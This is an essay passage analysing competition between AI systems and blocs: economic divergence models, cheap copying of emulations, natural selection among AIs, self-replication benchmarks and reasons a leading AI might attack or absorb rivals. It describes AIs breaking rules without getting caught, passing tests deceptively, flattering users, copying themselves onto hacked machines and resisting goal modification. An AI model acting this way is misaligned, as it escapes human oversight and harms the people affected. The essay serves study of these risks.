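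The leading AI company would also need help from existing manufacturers. Davidson pointed out that ASML could demand much of the profit, or wait six months and work with the second AI company. Kokotajlo thought the leader could buy ASML, hire away its staff or go directly to its suppliers. Davidson expected going to the suppliers to take months, using up most of the time the company has. He considered it unlikely that a single company could outgrow the world, but not absurd, because a company can coordinate its own trades better than a country can.

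### RAND's two-bloc model

In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) combines these arguments about growth and diffusion in one model. A decisive economic advantage is one that economic feedback keeps widening until the follower can no longer restore the balance. Unlike Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, it doesn't imply that the leader can dominate the world by force.

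The model follows three gaps between a leading and a following bloc:

- x is the gap in the quality of their AI.
- z is the gap in how widely they want to use it, called deployment.
- h is the gap in the hardware available to run it.

Each gap is a natural logarithm, so 0 means that the blocs are equal and 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much. The gaps change as follows:

dx/dt = φ + λ₁·x + β·min(z, h)

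dz/dt = ξ + ρ·x + λ₂·z − τ·max(z − h, 0)

dh/dt = ψ + μ·y + λ₃·h

The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's head start. They last between 3 and 24 months and then fade, so the long-run outcome depends on the other terms.

In the first equation, λ₁ is negative if the follower catches up by copying and positive if better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster. The term with β represents learning by doing, where a bloc that uses more AI gets more data and experience to improve it with. The leader learns only from the AI it can run, so this term uses the smaller of z and h.

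In the second equation, ρ measures how strongly improvements in AI encourage wider use. λ₂ is negative, because the follower gradually adopts AI too. The last term slows the leader down when its demand for AI exceeds what its hardware can run, and τ sets the strength of this effect.

In the third equation, y is the income gap and μ is the rate at which a richer bloc turns its extra income into extra hardware. λ₃ is negative because the follower builds its own hardware. The income gap grows with the gaps in technology and deployment.

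When hardware is plentiful and the head start has faded, the gaps close only if both of these conditions hold:

λ₁ + λ₂ < 0

λ₁·λ₂ > β·ρ

If λ₁ is positive, as in an intelligence explosion, the left side of the second condition is negative and the gaps must widen. The gaps can also widen when λ₁ is negative, if technology and deployment reinforce each other strongly enough. Suppose λ₁ and λ₂ are both −0.2, so that each gap would shrink by about 20% a year on its own, and the leader starts with twice the follower's technology and deployment. The table shows the leader's technology as a multiple of the follower's for three strengths of feedback.

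| β and ρ | At the start | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 6.6 | 170 |

A moderate change in feedback is enough to turn a fading lead into an overwhelming one. It is sufficient that better AI leads to wider use, which in turn improves the AI, even if the leader's research doesn't speed up its further research.

### What the simulations found

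Nobody knows the true values of most of these numbers, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The results varied with the length of the head start and with how fast investment responded to higher productivity. The gaps eventually closed in 20% to 24% of runs. In 39% to 62%, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. If the two started with equal incomes, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster to open a gap that large in that time.

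In the remaining runs, the gaps were widening slowly, and after 20 years the leader's income was on average only about 1.3 times the follower's. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but barely changed how often the blocs converged.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96% had a positive λ₁. Nearly all the others depended on the leader reinvesting its income in hardware. Only two reached that gap through the loop between technology and deployment alone, because in most such runs the leader's deployment soon outgrew its hardware.

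These percentages depend heavily on the range Sytsma chose for λ₁, −0.30 to 0.50. About 62% of that range is positive, so about 62% of runs were certain to diverge whatever the other values were. Separating the runs by the sign of λ₁ is more informative. Roughly 78% of the runs with a positive value reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of those with a negative value. More than half of the runs with a negative value converged.

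The upper limit of 0.50 is hard to justify. Sytsma began with Eth and Davidson's estimate that automated research could make software progress three to six times as fast, chose a value of four, and assumed that an eighth of the extra speed would remain as a gap between the blocs. The result is a difference between two growth rates, but λ₁ is the rate at which the gap compounds. If the leader progressed faster by a constant amount, the logarithm of its lead would rise in a straight line, whereas a positive λ₁ makes it rise exponentially.

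The sign of λ₁ also depends on r, the returns to AI research. It should be positive only if r exceeds 1 by enough to outweigh copying. With a fixed stock of chips, the effective r is probably below 1, so treating a positive λ₁ as the more common case seems too favorable to the leader.

Catch-up may also get stronger as the gap grows, because a follower that is further behind has more to copy. Sytsma notes that this would turn unlimited divergence into a very large but finite gap. If λ₁ = 0.1 − 0.02·x and the other feedback is absent, the gap settles at x = 5, where the leader's technology is about 150 times as good as the follower's. With λ₁ = 0.1 − 0.05·x, it settles at x = 2, where the leader's technology is about 7 times as good. Having more to copy did not stop Mali from falling further behind Britain, which is a reason not to count on this effect.

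The model tracks only ratios between the blocs, so even a follower that falls a hundredfold behind may have lost share without becoming poorer. For example, a follower that grew 5% a year would be 2.7 times as rich after 20 years.

### Can the follower stop the divergence?

Sytsma also reran the cases that had ended in a hundredfold gap, with the follower acting once the leader's income reached five times its own. Under "denial", the follower restricted the leader's access to chips and slowed the leader's research and hardware investment. Under "containment", the follower limited the use of the leader's AI in other countries, for example through technical standards and government purchasing rules. The table shows how often each policy prevented the hundredfold gap within the 20 years.

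| Measure | Technology gap feeds itself | All other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Denial works much better when the leader's advantage comes from hardware and income, because it restricts both. When the technology gap is self-reinforcing, even strong denial delays a hundredfold gap by only about 1.3 years on average. If strong denial begins earlier, while the gap is still small, it prevents about a quarter of these cases.

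The high figure for the other cases comes from only about 80 runs. Sytsma also changed the model's numbers directly, without asking how a follower with a fifth of the leader's income could enforce such measures. A follower would have a much better chance of enforcing them if it or its allies controlled an essential part of the chip supply, as the Netherlands does through ASML.

### When hardware holds the leader back

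Scarce chips and electricity initially slow a leader down. It may have better AI than its rivals but be unable to run enough of it to benefit, which gives them time to catch up. But if the leader earns more and spends the money on hardware, scarcity can become its protection, because rivals can't afford to follow. In Sytsma's model, when hardware is scarce and investment responds quickly, the gap widens if

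β·μ > λ₁·(λ₃ + μ)

The left side is the strength of the loop in which income pays for hardware and the additional AI produces learning. If λ₁ and λ₃ are both −0.2 and learning by doing is strong (β = 0.9), the two sides are equal when μ is about 0.036. Hardware shortages hold the leader back until the follower catches up if μ is below that value, but help keep the follower behind if μ is above it.

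Sytsma roughly equates μ with the share of national output that a country invests in AI infrastructure, so this threshold is about 3.6% of output. Worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in late 2025 was about 0.4% of world output. The United States was probably closer to the threshold, since the Council of Economic Advisers estimates that AI investment added to American output at an annual rate of 1.3% in the first half of that year. The exact threshold depends on uncertain values for learning and copying, but a country that treated AI as a wartime priority could plausibly exceed it.

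Construction time limits how quickly a leader can do this. Sytsma cites 2.5 to 6.5 years to build a chip factory and 1.25 to 5.5 years to build a data center. At those speeds, a developer with a six-month software lead cannot build either before its rivals catch up. It would have to buy existing hardware or use robots that build much faster than people do. Until then, the shortage favors whoever already owns the chips and the power, which may not be the bloc with the best AI.

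The model treats chips, data centers and energy as one resource. As separate resources, they could divide economic power between the blocs. A leader with plenty of chips but too little electricity might have to pay to use a follower's power stations, and the follower could spend that income on chips.

### Unclaimed resources

Davidson's second argument, which he makes separately in the Forethought essay, concerns resources that nobody owns yet, unlike most of the useful land, factories and power stations on Earth. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. If technology made it possible to collect the rest, a country that claimed most of it would have far more energy than all the others together.

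A lead in output might not be enough for the leader to claim more than its current share. If a country with 60% of world output tried to take everything, the others would see the danger and might stake their own claims, perhaps ending up with the remaining 40%. The leader would gain more only if the contest favored whoever arrived first, for instance because early solar collectors could power the construction of many more. Davidson thinks this is plausible but doesn't try to settle it.

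Space could also make a temporary lead permanent without such an advantage. Suppose one country produces 90% of world output because its technology is far ahead. Once technology approaches its physical limits, the leader stops improving and the others can catch up by copying what it knows. But if the leader has meanwhile claimed 90% of the solar system's energy, catching up in technology won't give the others any of that energy back. They would have no way to regain their former share, even if they kept every power station they now own.

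## What does cheap copying do to the competition?

A leader can also expand without inventing anything. Once a company has trained an AI, it can run as many copies as its chips can support. People need about 20 years of care and schooling before they start work, but a copied AI can start at once.

Self-improvement makes an AI more capable, whereas copying only lets it do more work. A thousand copies of a mediocre researcher get more done than one, but each is still mediocre. Self-improvement slows when good ideas get harder to find, while copying stops when there are no chips left to run more copies.

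Suppose there are a million chips, nearly all idle, and each can run one copy of an AI. Systems A and B start with 1,000 copies each. A doubles its numbers every day and B every week. The idle chips run out after about ten days, when A has about 997,000 copies and B has about 2,700. B has more copies than it started with, although its share of all copies has fallen from 50% to 0.3%.

After that, A's speed at copying is of little use. If factories increase the supply of chips by 30% a year, A's numbers can grow by only about 30% a year unless it takes B's chips. Its next doubling will take more than two and a half years, compared with a day for each of its first ones. Copying quickly lets A take the idle chips, but then the systems have to compete for chips that somebody already owns or is about to sell.

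### Copying until the profit is gone

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) reasoned through how this competition would end. He wrote about uploads, software models of individual human brains, because he thought they might arrive before anyone could design a human-level AI from scratch.

One of his examples is an upload who works as a contract lawyer. Somebody offers to lend her the money for a new computer brain and body so that she can copy herself. She agrees if she expects the copy to repay the loan and still have a life worth living. Many uploads might refuse, but a few willing ones can keep copying themselves, and contract lawyers' pay soon falls to about the lowest wage that any of these uploads will accept. There are then more contract lawyers than before, a large fraction of them copies of one person, and many of the original lawyers have lost their jobs.

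Suppose customers spend $1 million a day on contract law no matter how cheap it gets, and running an upload costs $10 a day.

| Uploads at work | Earnings of each per day | Left after running costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1,000 | $990 |
| 10,000 | $100 | $90 |
| 50,000 | $20 | $10 |
| 100,000 | $10 | $0 |

An upload that wants $10 a day for leisure stops making copies when there are 50,000 lawyers. If another upload is content with no leisure, it keeps making copies until there are 100,000, and the first must then give up its leisure or shut down. The upload that can live on the least displaces the others, much as the species with the lowest R\* does in Tilman's theory.

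The profit also disappears if chips are scarce. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, points out that people who want to run more copies will bid up the price of hardware until running a copy costs as much as it earns. With only enough chips for 20,000 lawyers, each would earn $50 a day, and the daily cost of running one would rise to $50, with the increase going to the chip owners.

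Hanson didn't expect uploads to become as poor as possible. An upload that made copies just because it liked having them would multiply for a while and then run short of money. He thought the winners in the long run would be the uploads that earned the highest return on all their spending, including spending on leisure. Spending that didn't pay for itself would disappear. Total wealth would still rise, because many more minds would be working.

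He also described things that would slow the process. New workers take time to learn each job, and a large family of identical minds may do badly at creative work, which benefits from different ways of thinking.

Hanson later expanded the scenario into a book, *The Age of Em* (2016), in which competition again pushes most wages down to near subsistence. In *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, an interview with Hanson, Fitch noted that Hanson gave odds of less than one in a thousand that the whole forecast would prove accurate. An Econlib review (2016) accepted the premise of brain emulation but found the reasoning not rigorous enough. The argument about wages is simpler than the book and can hold even if other details in the book are wrong.

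Hanson's argument about uploads needs some adjustment for today's AI, which isn't paid wages. The company that owns a model decides how many copies to run. If no other model can do the same work, the company can limit the number of copies and charge far more than they cost to run. Hanson expected some families of uploads to do this too, partly to recover the cost of training.

Such restraint is hard to keep up when several companies have models of similar ability, because each can take customers from the others by cutting its price. It is harder still with open-weight models, since anyone with enough chips can run a copy. A slow-growing AI that does the same work then has to accept roughly the price at which its cheapest competitor breaks even, and human wages come under the same pressure. This can happen even if the leader ignores the slow AI.

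### Groups of copies with shared aims

Shulman argued that groups would win this competition. He defined a superorganism as a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. If the members don't mind deletion, the group can use its hardware in ways that individuals concerned with their own survival would resist.

People work much better when rested and interested than when tired or bored. A superorganism could save an emulation's state at its best moment, start a fresh copy for each short job, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply productivity severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. A superorganism that produces three times as much per chip can pay three times as much rent for each chip and still break even. Individual emulations that depend on wages could then no longer afford the hardware they run on.

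The group could also experiment on itself, for example by teaching the same subject to thousands of copies in different ways, keeping the copies that learned best and deleting the rest. Copies of a thoroughly tested emulation would share its loyalties, and regular deletion would leave little time for those loyalties to change. The copies could also agree to limit their own numbers, which would keep prices high even without copyright law.

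Shulman extended the argument to war. Suppose a surprise attack would destroy the enemy, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. That would be a catastrophe for individuals who care about their own survival, but a superorganism could replace its losses as it built new hardware, so it might still attack.

In Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replied that shared values take a lot to maintain and that coordination doesn't depend on them as much as Shulman supposed. Loyalty is often strong within teams and firms but much weaker within nations. If every copy goes back to the same saved state, the group loses what each one learned on its job, and there may be no easy way to merge a thousand specialists into one mind. Property rights, contracts and trade already provide most of the benefits Shulman described. An upload can agree to the terms of a copy's life before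 making the copy, including when that life must end. Hanson concluded that organizations of emulations might be somewhat larger than human ones, but saw no reason to expect them to cover a whole civilization.

Some of what Shulman described is already routine for language models. Companies start many copies from the same weights and shut them down when the work is finished. Since every developer can do this, it gives none of them an advantage. Hanson's objection about lost learning is weaker for these models, because a developer can train the next version on records of what many copies did.

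His doubts about shared aims apply better. Copies of one model often work for competing customers, as in Grace's example. A developer that kept most of its copies for its own projects would be closer to a superorganism.

### Does natural selection apply to AI?

If some kinds of AI are copied more than others, the traits that lead to copying will gradually spread through the population, whether or not anyone wants them. Bostrom warned about this in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). As Shulman summarizes the warning, unrestrained competition among emulations could largely remove happiness, humor and conscious experience from the future. Minds that used resources for these things would lose ground to those that devoted everything to competing.

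Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applied the idea to AI in general. He calls an AI selfish if it behaves in ways that spread its own information at others' expense, whether or not it intends to. His argument starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection.

| Condition | How AI meets it | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Variation: individuals differ | Companies build different models, and customers adapt them | Exact copies don't differ |
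| Inheritance: new individuals resemble earlier ones | Developers reuse weights, code, data and training methods | Developers redesign systems and borrow from rivals |
| Differential success: some types spread more than others | Customers and developers keep what works best | Law or agreement can limit the spread of successful types |

Living things vary partly because they copy their genes imperfectly. Computers copy files almost without error, so a million copies of one model have very few differences for selection to act on. Selection can still favor one model over another. Companies deliberately create variety by training new models, and customers add more when they give the same model different instructions and tools. Hendrycks expects variety to persist because specialized agents do better at specialized jobs, and because identical agents would all have the same weaknesses.

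AI clearly meets the inheritance condition too, but inheritance works differently than in biology. Animals inherit traits mainly from their parents, while an AI company can take a method from a competitor or start again with a new design. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich treat this as a reason to expect natural selection to have a weaker effect on AI. The more widely companies share improvements, the less sense it makes to speak of separate family lines competing.

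Differential success is the easiest condition to establish, since companies already run far more copies of some models than of others. Hendrycks worries about which traits will bring success. A company might tell its AI never to break the law, while a less scrupulous rival tells its AI not to get caught breaking it. The rival's AI has more options, so it may earn more, and other companies may then copy it.

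A small advantage of this kind could be enough to make rule-breaking common. Suppose 1% of AI agents break rules whenever they can get away with it, and that their numbers rise 10% a month relative to those of honest agents. After about four years, half of all agents would be rule-breakers, even if nobody wanted that result.

### Selection by breeders

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions, but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding also meets the conditions. Breeders choose which dogs reproduce, and they have produced many gentle, obedient breeds as well as fighting dogs, depending on what they wanted.

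Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that standard, AI is still domesticated, because developers decide which models to train, copy and withdraw. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks starts with a broad definition of natural selection, which includes breeding, and then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection in the wild. They add that "domesticated" doesn't mean safe, since an army could breed AIs to kill.

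In the example of the rule-breaking agents, inspectors would reverse the trend if they found and removed a little over 9% of the rule-breakers each month. They would need to keep recognizing rule-breakers, and the companies that profit from these agents would have to allow the removals.

Hendrycks doubts that people would select against selfish AIs. People who choose between AIs must compete themselves, so they pick what keeps them in business. He points out that deep learning systems, which perform better but are hard to understand, have replaced older, rule-based programs whose workings people could inspect. If removing selfish traits makes one developer's AI perform worse, another developer can choose not to remove them. People may also come to depend on an AI too heavily to withdraw it.

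Boudry and Friederich observe that flying became safer even as airlines competed, because passengers cared about safety and governments regulated it. Nuclear power also became safer. They concede that AI is harder to regulate, since it has many more uses and even its makers don't fully understand how it works, but they see no reason why either difference should favor selfishness in particular.

But breeders can select only for what they can observe. An AI that understands its situation might behave well during tests to survive them. Boudry and Friederich answer that such an AI would already have to be selfish, so the argument is circular. That reply works against elaborate plots, but an AI can learn to flatter people without plotting or being selfish to begin with. If people reward answers that seem right to them, training can favor an AI that tells them what they want to hear, a problem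 Hendrycks describes.

We can therefore predict very little from Lewontin's conditions alone, because the direction of selection depends on what buyers and regulators reward and how well they can detect what they don't want. Boudry still takes the evolutionary danger seriously in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026). He finds it strange that people have neglected it, given that selection has a proven record of producing selfish and aggressive creatures and works in computers as well as in living things.

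### Can AIs copy themselves without permission?

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AIs could gravely endanger human societies if they copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing power. Such AIs would be feral, like domesticated animals that escape and breed on their own. Several groups have therefore tested whether AI agents could go feral.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) developed RepliBench, which divides self-replication into smaller abilities, such as obtaining computing power and copying a model's weights onto it. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, success rates on its self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The tasks were simplified, and a model that can do most of the steps separately may still fail to complete them in sequence. *SOCK* (2025) introduced another benchmark, which uses five tasks to give each model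 a single score for its ability to replicate.

By May 2026, AI agents in tests had broken into vulnerable computers, copied a model's weights onto them and started working replicas, which then attacked further targets. The most successful model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 81% of attempts.

A model that can copy itself won't necessarily try to. AISI had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously as of its report, which covers models released up to October 2025. In separate tests, more than half of 21 models showed a marked tendency to replicate excessively under pressure. But the testers had designed those tasks to bring the agents' objectives into conflict with their users', so the result shows that circumstances can provoke the behavior but is weak evidence of how often it would arise in ordinary use.

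An escaped copy also needs hardware that can run it. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. If each chip has 200 gigabytes of memory, the model needs at least five chips working together. Most computers on the internet couldn't run it, and the owners of those that could might notice someone else using them. Smaller models could spread more easily but would be less capable.

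For these reasons, escaped copies would probably start with far fewer chips than a leading company has in its own data centers. They could still do serious damage, and they might earn or steal enough to expand. But a slow-growing AI is more likely to lose its chips to copies that a company runs on purpose.

### Could the selection stop?

An AI that values its present goals has a reason to stop its successors from changing them. It could check each new copy against a saved original, or delete copies before they drift, as in a superorganism. Boudry and Friederich think highly intelligent AIs would plan their own development and be unlikely to leave it to blind evolution.

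That could stop evolution within one family of copies, but families would still compete with each other. Shulman imagines a change to an emulation's software that makes it more productive but also more likely to go insane or change its values. If emulations earn just enough to keep running, those that refuse the change may be unable to afford their hardware, so an AI that preserves its goals perfectly may still not survive.

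A limit on copying would remove much of this pressure. If the law allowed only 10,000 uploaded contract lawyers, each would keep earning $100 a day and have $90 left for other things, as long as chip owners couldn't raise their rents to match. But any country that ignored the limit could take the work, so the limit would have to apply everywhere. Shulman concluded that superorganisms would tend to predominate unless a singleton controlled the competition.

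He also thought copying would make a singleton easier to create. Two powers that distrusted each other could send joint teams of copies to inspect both territories. The teams would return regularly to their saved states, so neither side could use them to collect secrets. Within one country, a government could assign a loyal copy to watch every resident. Shulman noted that the government could use these copies to enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent dictatorship.

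## Would the leader attack, absorb or leave alone its slower rivals?

A system with a large lead could take its rivals' chips and territory by force, buy them out or merge with them, or ignore them while it grows. The choice depends partly on whether a government is in charge, with citizens and allies to consider, or an AI acting on its own goals, which may have neither.

### Reasons to attack

Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and fewer threats, so an AI could have a reason to attack its rivals without being hostile to them. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro developed this argument in 2007 and 2008. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of one of his talks, predicts that almost every sufficiently powerful AI will arrive at a similar design as it learns and improves itself. In *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (2007), he writes that such systems would tend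 to protect their goals from modification, try to prevent others from harming them, and acquire resources and use them efficiently.

Suppose an AI's only goal is to prove theorems. More chips would let it prove more of them, and a rival that might take its chips could stop it from proving any. Omohundro's argument establishes that resources and safety are useful to such an AI, but not that attacking rivals is the best way to get them. The AI would prove fewer theorems if it started a war and lost, and buying chips might take fewer resources than seizing them.

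Bostrom argued that an AI far enough ahead would probably use its lead to form a singleton, because what restrains human organizations would restrain an AI less. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022) sets out his reasoning: people often value a second fortune less than the first, follow rules instead of calculating the best outcome, doubt their own strength and have trouble coordinating.

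Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* illustrates this with a bet in which you stake everything you own on an even chance of doubling it. Most people would refuse, even if the chance of winning rose to 60%. An AI that valued every additional unit of resources as much as the last would accept at 60%, because on average it would end up with 20% more.

Not every AI would value resources in this way. Wu points out that an AI with several goals might need different resources for each, and might find that controlling the world was not the best way to get them. If people still direct the leading AI, their caution would also affect how it treats its rivals.

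Governments could have a more familiar motive for attacking, to disarm their enemies. A country that is slightly behind in drones can still protect itself with nuclear weapons. In *Arms Races and Intelligence Explosions*, Shulman and Armstrong (2011) argued that these might not protect a country a few months behind in AI, because the leader could be many generations of technology ahead by the time the follower's own intelligence explosion began. If a generation of weapons normally takes ten years to develop and AI makes development a hundred times faster, a new generation arrives about every five weeks. A nine-month lead then amounts to seven or eight generations. By comparison, the first five nuclear powers first tested bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, with gaps of three to eight years.

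The leader would still have to build and test any weapons it designed that quickly. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney doubts that even an early superintelligence could disable a whole nuclear arsenal. A country can keep its launch systems off every network, and an attempt to block the missiles mechanically, for example with tiny drones, would probably miss some, so dozens of warheads might survive.

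Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage, which makes a country almost certain to win, from an overwhelming one, which lets it win while losing almost nothing. A leader that would lose several cities while winning has only a decisive advantage, and might well decide not to attack.

*Paths to singleton* observes that the most valuable thing a conqueror can capture is often the people, and that enslaving them destroys much of their value. This is another reason conquest has usually been a poor investment. A leading AI might not have this problem, because it could delete the slower AI, copy itself onto the captured chips and use them at least as well as the previous owner did.

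### Why the slower side might strike first

The slower side may have the stronger reason to attack, because it can expect its position to get worse. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why countries fight, given that war is expensive and some division of the prize would leave both sides better off. One of his answers is that they may be unable to trust each other to keep to the division, which he called a commitment problem.

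Suppose A and B share a prize worth 1 each year, such as the use of the world's chips. Both value next year's income at 0.9 times this year's, so holding the whole prize forever is worth 10. The winner of a war gets the whole prize from then on, but each side loses the equivalent of 0.1 a year by fighting. A and B are equally strong today, but from next year A would have a 90% chance of winning.

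If B fights now, it expects half of 10, minus costs of 1, or 4.0. If it keeps the peace, the most A can give it this year is the whole prize, worth 1. From next year, A would expect 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 a year from a war, so it would never concede more than 0.2 a year to avoid one. In today's terms, those concessions are worth 0.9 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.8. Peace is therefore worth at most 2.8 to B, so B does better by attacking.

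Peace is worth even 2.8 to B only if A is generous. By next year B would expect nothing from a war, so it would have no reason to fight even if A offered it nothing. In Fearon's model A uses this bargaining power fully, so peace is worth only 1.0 to B.

Both sides would prefer a permanent even split, worth 5.0 to each, to war. But nothing would force A to keep to the split once A was stronger. B attacks because it fears the terms it would have to accept in peacetime, even though it understands A's intentions perfectly and doesn't expect A to attack.

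The speed of the change matters as much as its size. Peace is possible in the same model if A's chance of winning rises to 90% over five years, in steps of about seven to nine percentage points. A can give B nearly the whole prize in each of those years, so B never gains by attacking. A slow takeoff would leave time for such bargains, while a sudden one might not.

A could also make itself less threatening by giving up some of its new strength. Fearon notes that European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains, which reduced the rivals' incentive to start a preventive war. A leading AI developer could share its models or chips for the same reason. Asking the weaker side for concessions is more dangerous if the concessions would weaken it further. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands, partly because it believed Stalin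 would use them to demand more, and the two countries went to war. A follower might refuse to give up data centers because it feared the leader would use them to demand more.

These numbers are not a forecast. German leaders in 1914 feared Russia's growing power, but Fearon doubts that this fear alone caused the First World War. The result also depends on how much each side would lose by fighting. If each lost 0.4 a year by fighting instead of 0.1, B would gain nothing by attacking, even if it expected to receive nothing after the first year. Both sides would surely lose more than that in a nuclear war. They would lose much less from sabotage, so it is a more plausible first move.

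### Threats of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed turning this temptation into a system of deterrence, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Each major power would threaten to disable any rival's AI project that seemed about to give that rival sole control of a superintelligence, an AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work. The attacks could start with hacking and escalate to missile strikes on data centers.

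*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that threats of sabotage are realistic because AI projects are easy to damage. These projects need huge data centers that give off too much heat to hide easily underground, and most laboratories have weak security. The clearest trigger for sabotage would be fully autonomous AI research, the most likely way for one country to leap ahead.

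Delaney broke the proposal down into three claims about the United States and China, and estimated how likely each is if the earlier ones are true.

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% |
| China then delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage | 60% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

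Multiplying these estimates gives about 25%. They are one researcher's judgments, but they illustrate how many conditions must be met for the slower side to restrain the leader by threats alone.

Many critics focus on whether a country could tell when to act. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* objects that the proposed limits are unclear and hard to monitor, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that countries can't reliably observe each other's progress. Satellites can find a data center but can't show which algorithms it is running. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague limits can still deter. The United States has never specified which cyberattack would provoke a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid. They also expect automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to respond.

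In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that AI deterrence differs too much from nuclear deterrence, which requires each side to know who attacked it and to be able to strike back. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage needs neither, because its purpose is to stop a project before it succeeds. That seems right, but acting that early makes mistakes more likely, because a country has to act on a guess about what its rival is about to build.

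RAND researchers raised the more serious objection that a country loses about as much by giving up an AI project as by having a rival destroy it. Suppose sabotage would stop the leader's project 60% of the time. The leader then has a 40% chance of success if it continues and none if it stops. The threat deters the leader only if it would lose more than the project to sabotage, or if stopping brings some benefit.

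Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can still push a leader toward less risky methods and force it to spend money protecting its data centers. The main benefit of stopping would probably be that the rival stops too. Delaney thinks a China worried enough to attack American data centers would probably also accept limits on its own AI. The threats would then mainly bring both sides to an agreement.

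### Absorbing rivals

Taking over a competitor often costs more than it is worth, even when the owner is willing to sell. Employees and departments in large organizations pursue their own interests, which causes conflict and means managers have to check on them. The resulting costs grow faster than the number of people, so most companies stop growing at some point.

In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), the computer engineer Wei Dai argued that AI could remove this limit on company growth. If every worker in a company is an AI that shares the chief executive's aims, most of the costs of conflicting interests disappear, and the company can keep absorbing other companies.

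Suppose every worker produces 1 unit, every company has fixed costs of 100 units, and every pair of workers in the same company loses 0.001 units to conflict and checking. Suppose also that shared aims would cut that loss by 99%. The table shows total output after costs for two companies with 1,000 workers each, before and after a merger.

| Workers | Two separate companies | One merged company |
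|---|---|---|
| People with their own interests | 801 | −99 |
| AIs with shared aims | 1,790 | 1,880 |

The merger is a disaster for the human companies, but it saves the AI companies one set of fixed costs and adds very little conflict.

*What fully automated firms will look like* gives the example of an AI version of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Pichai cannot personally supervise 200,000 employees, but the AI version could replace all 30,000 middle managers with copies of itself, which could review every piece of code and handle every negotiation.

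But shared aims don't remove every disadvantage of size. Hanson's objection to superorganisms applies here too, because copies that learn different things on the job may have no easy way to combine what they have learned.

Dai expected some governments to go further, taking over all their country's productive resources and putting one AI in charge. If this made the country more productive, other countries would have to copy it or fall behind. Slower domestic companies might then disappear as separate organizations before any foreign rival did.

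### Merging by agreement

Two AIs could also combine their goals, as Dai had described earlier in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*. Each AI has a utility function, which ranks outcomes by how well they serve its goals. The two could build a joint successor whose utility function is a weighted sum of theirs, hand it their resources and shut down. If one AI wants theorems and the other wants music, the successor would produce both, in proportions that depend on the weights.

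Such a merger could solve Fearon's commitment problem, because A would no longer exist as a separate, stronger party that could break the promise. In the worked example, each side expects 4.0 out of 10 from fighting now, so both would prefer any merger that gave B's goals a weight between 40% and 60%. If B could not attack, A would have little reason to offer those terms and could wait until B was weaker. The weight given to a slow system's goals depends on how much harm it could do at the time of the deal, so it should negotiate early.

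Both sides would have to check that the successor has the agreed goals and that neither has kept a secret copy of itself. Nobody has shown that AIs could do this reliably. Today's models also lack explicit utility functions to add together. Dai's other argument, about copies that all serve one person, doesn't depend on this, so absorption by purchase seems more likely than a true merger for now.

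Some AIs might be unable to merge. An AI that lets its owners shut it down or change its goals can't guarantee that it will keep to the agreed weights. If its rivals can merge and it can't, this safety feature puts it at a disadvantage.

### Reasons to leave rivals alone

A very large lead can make the slower systems hardly worth attacking. Suppose they hold 1% of all resources and the leader holds the rest. Seizing everything they have would increase the leader's resources by about 1%. If the leader is doubling every month, it grows that much in about ten hours anyway. A war that delayed its growth by a day would lose it more than it gained. The leader would also lose whatever it was buying from the others, because trade would stop.

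The leader has more reason to take its rivals' resources once it runs out of new ones to claim. It can no longer grow for another ten hours instead, so taking the rivals' 1% becomes one of the few ways left to expand. The leader may also attack a rival with few resources if it expects that rival to become dangerous, as a small company with a better design might.

Agreements can protect slower systems if somebody can enforce them. After the Second World War, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear technology under international control. According to Dialogue Review, the plan collapsed because Stalin saw that American allies could easily outvote the Soviet Union. A slower system has to believe that an agreement will still bind the leader once the leader has grown stronger.

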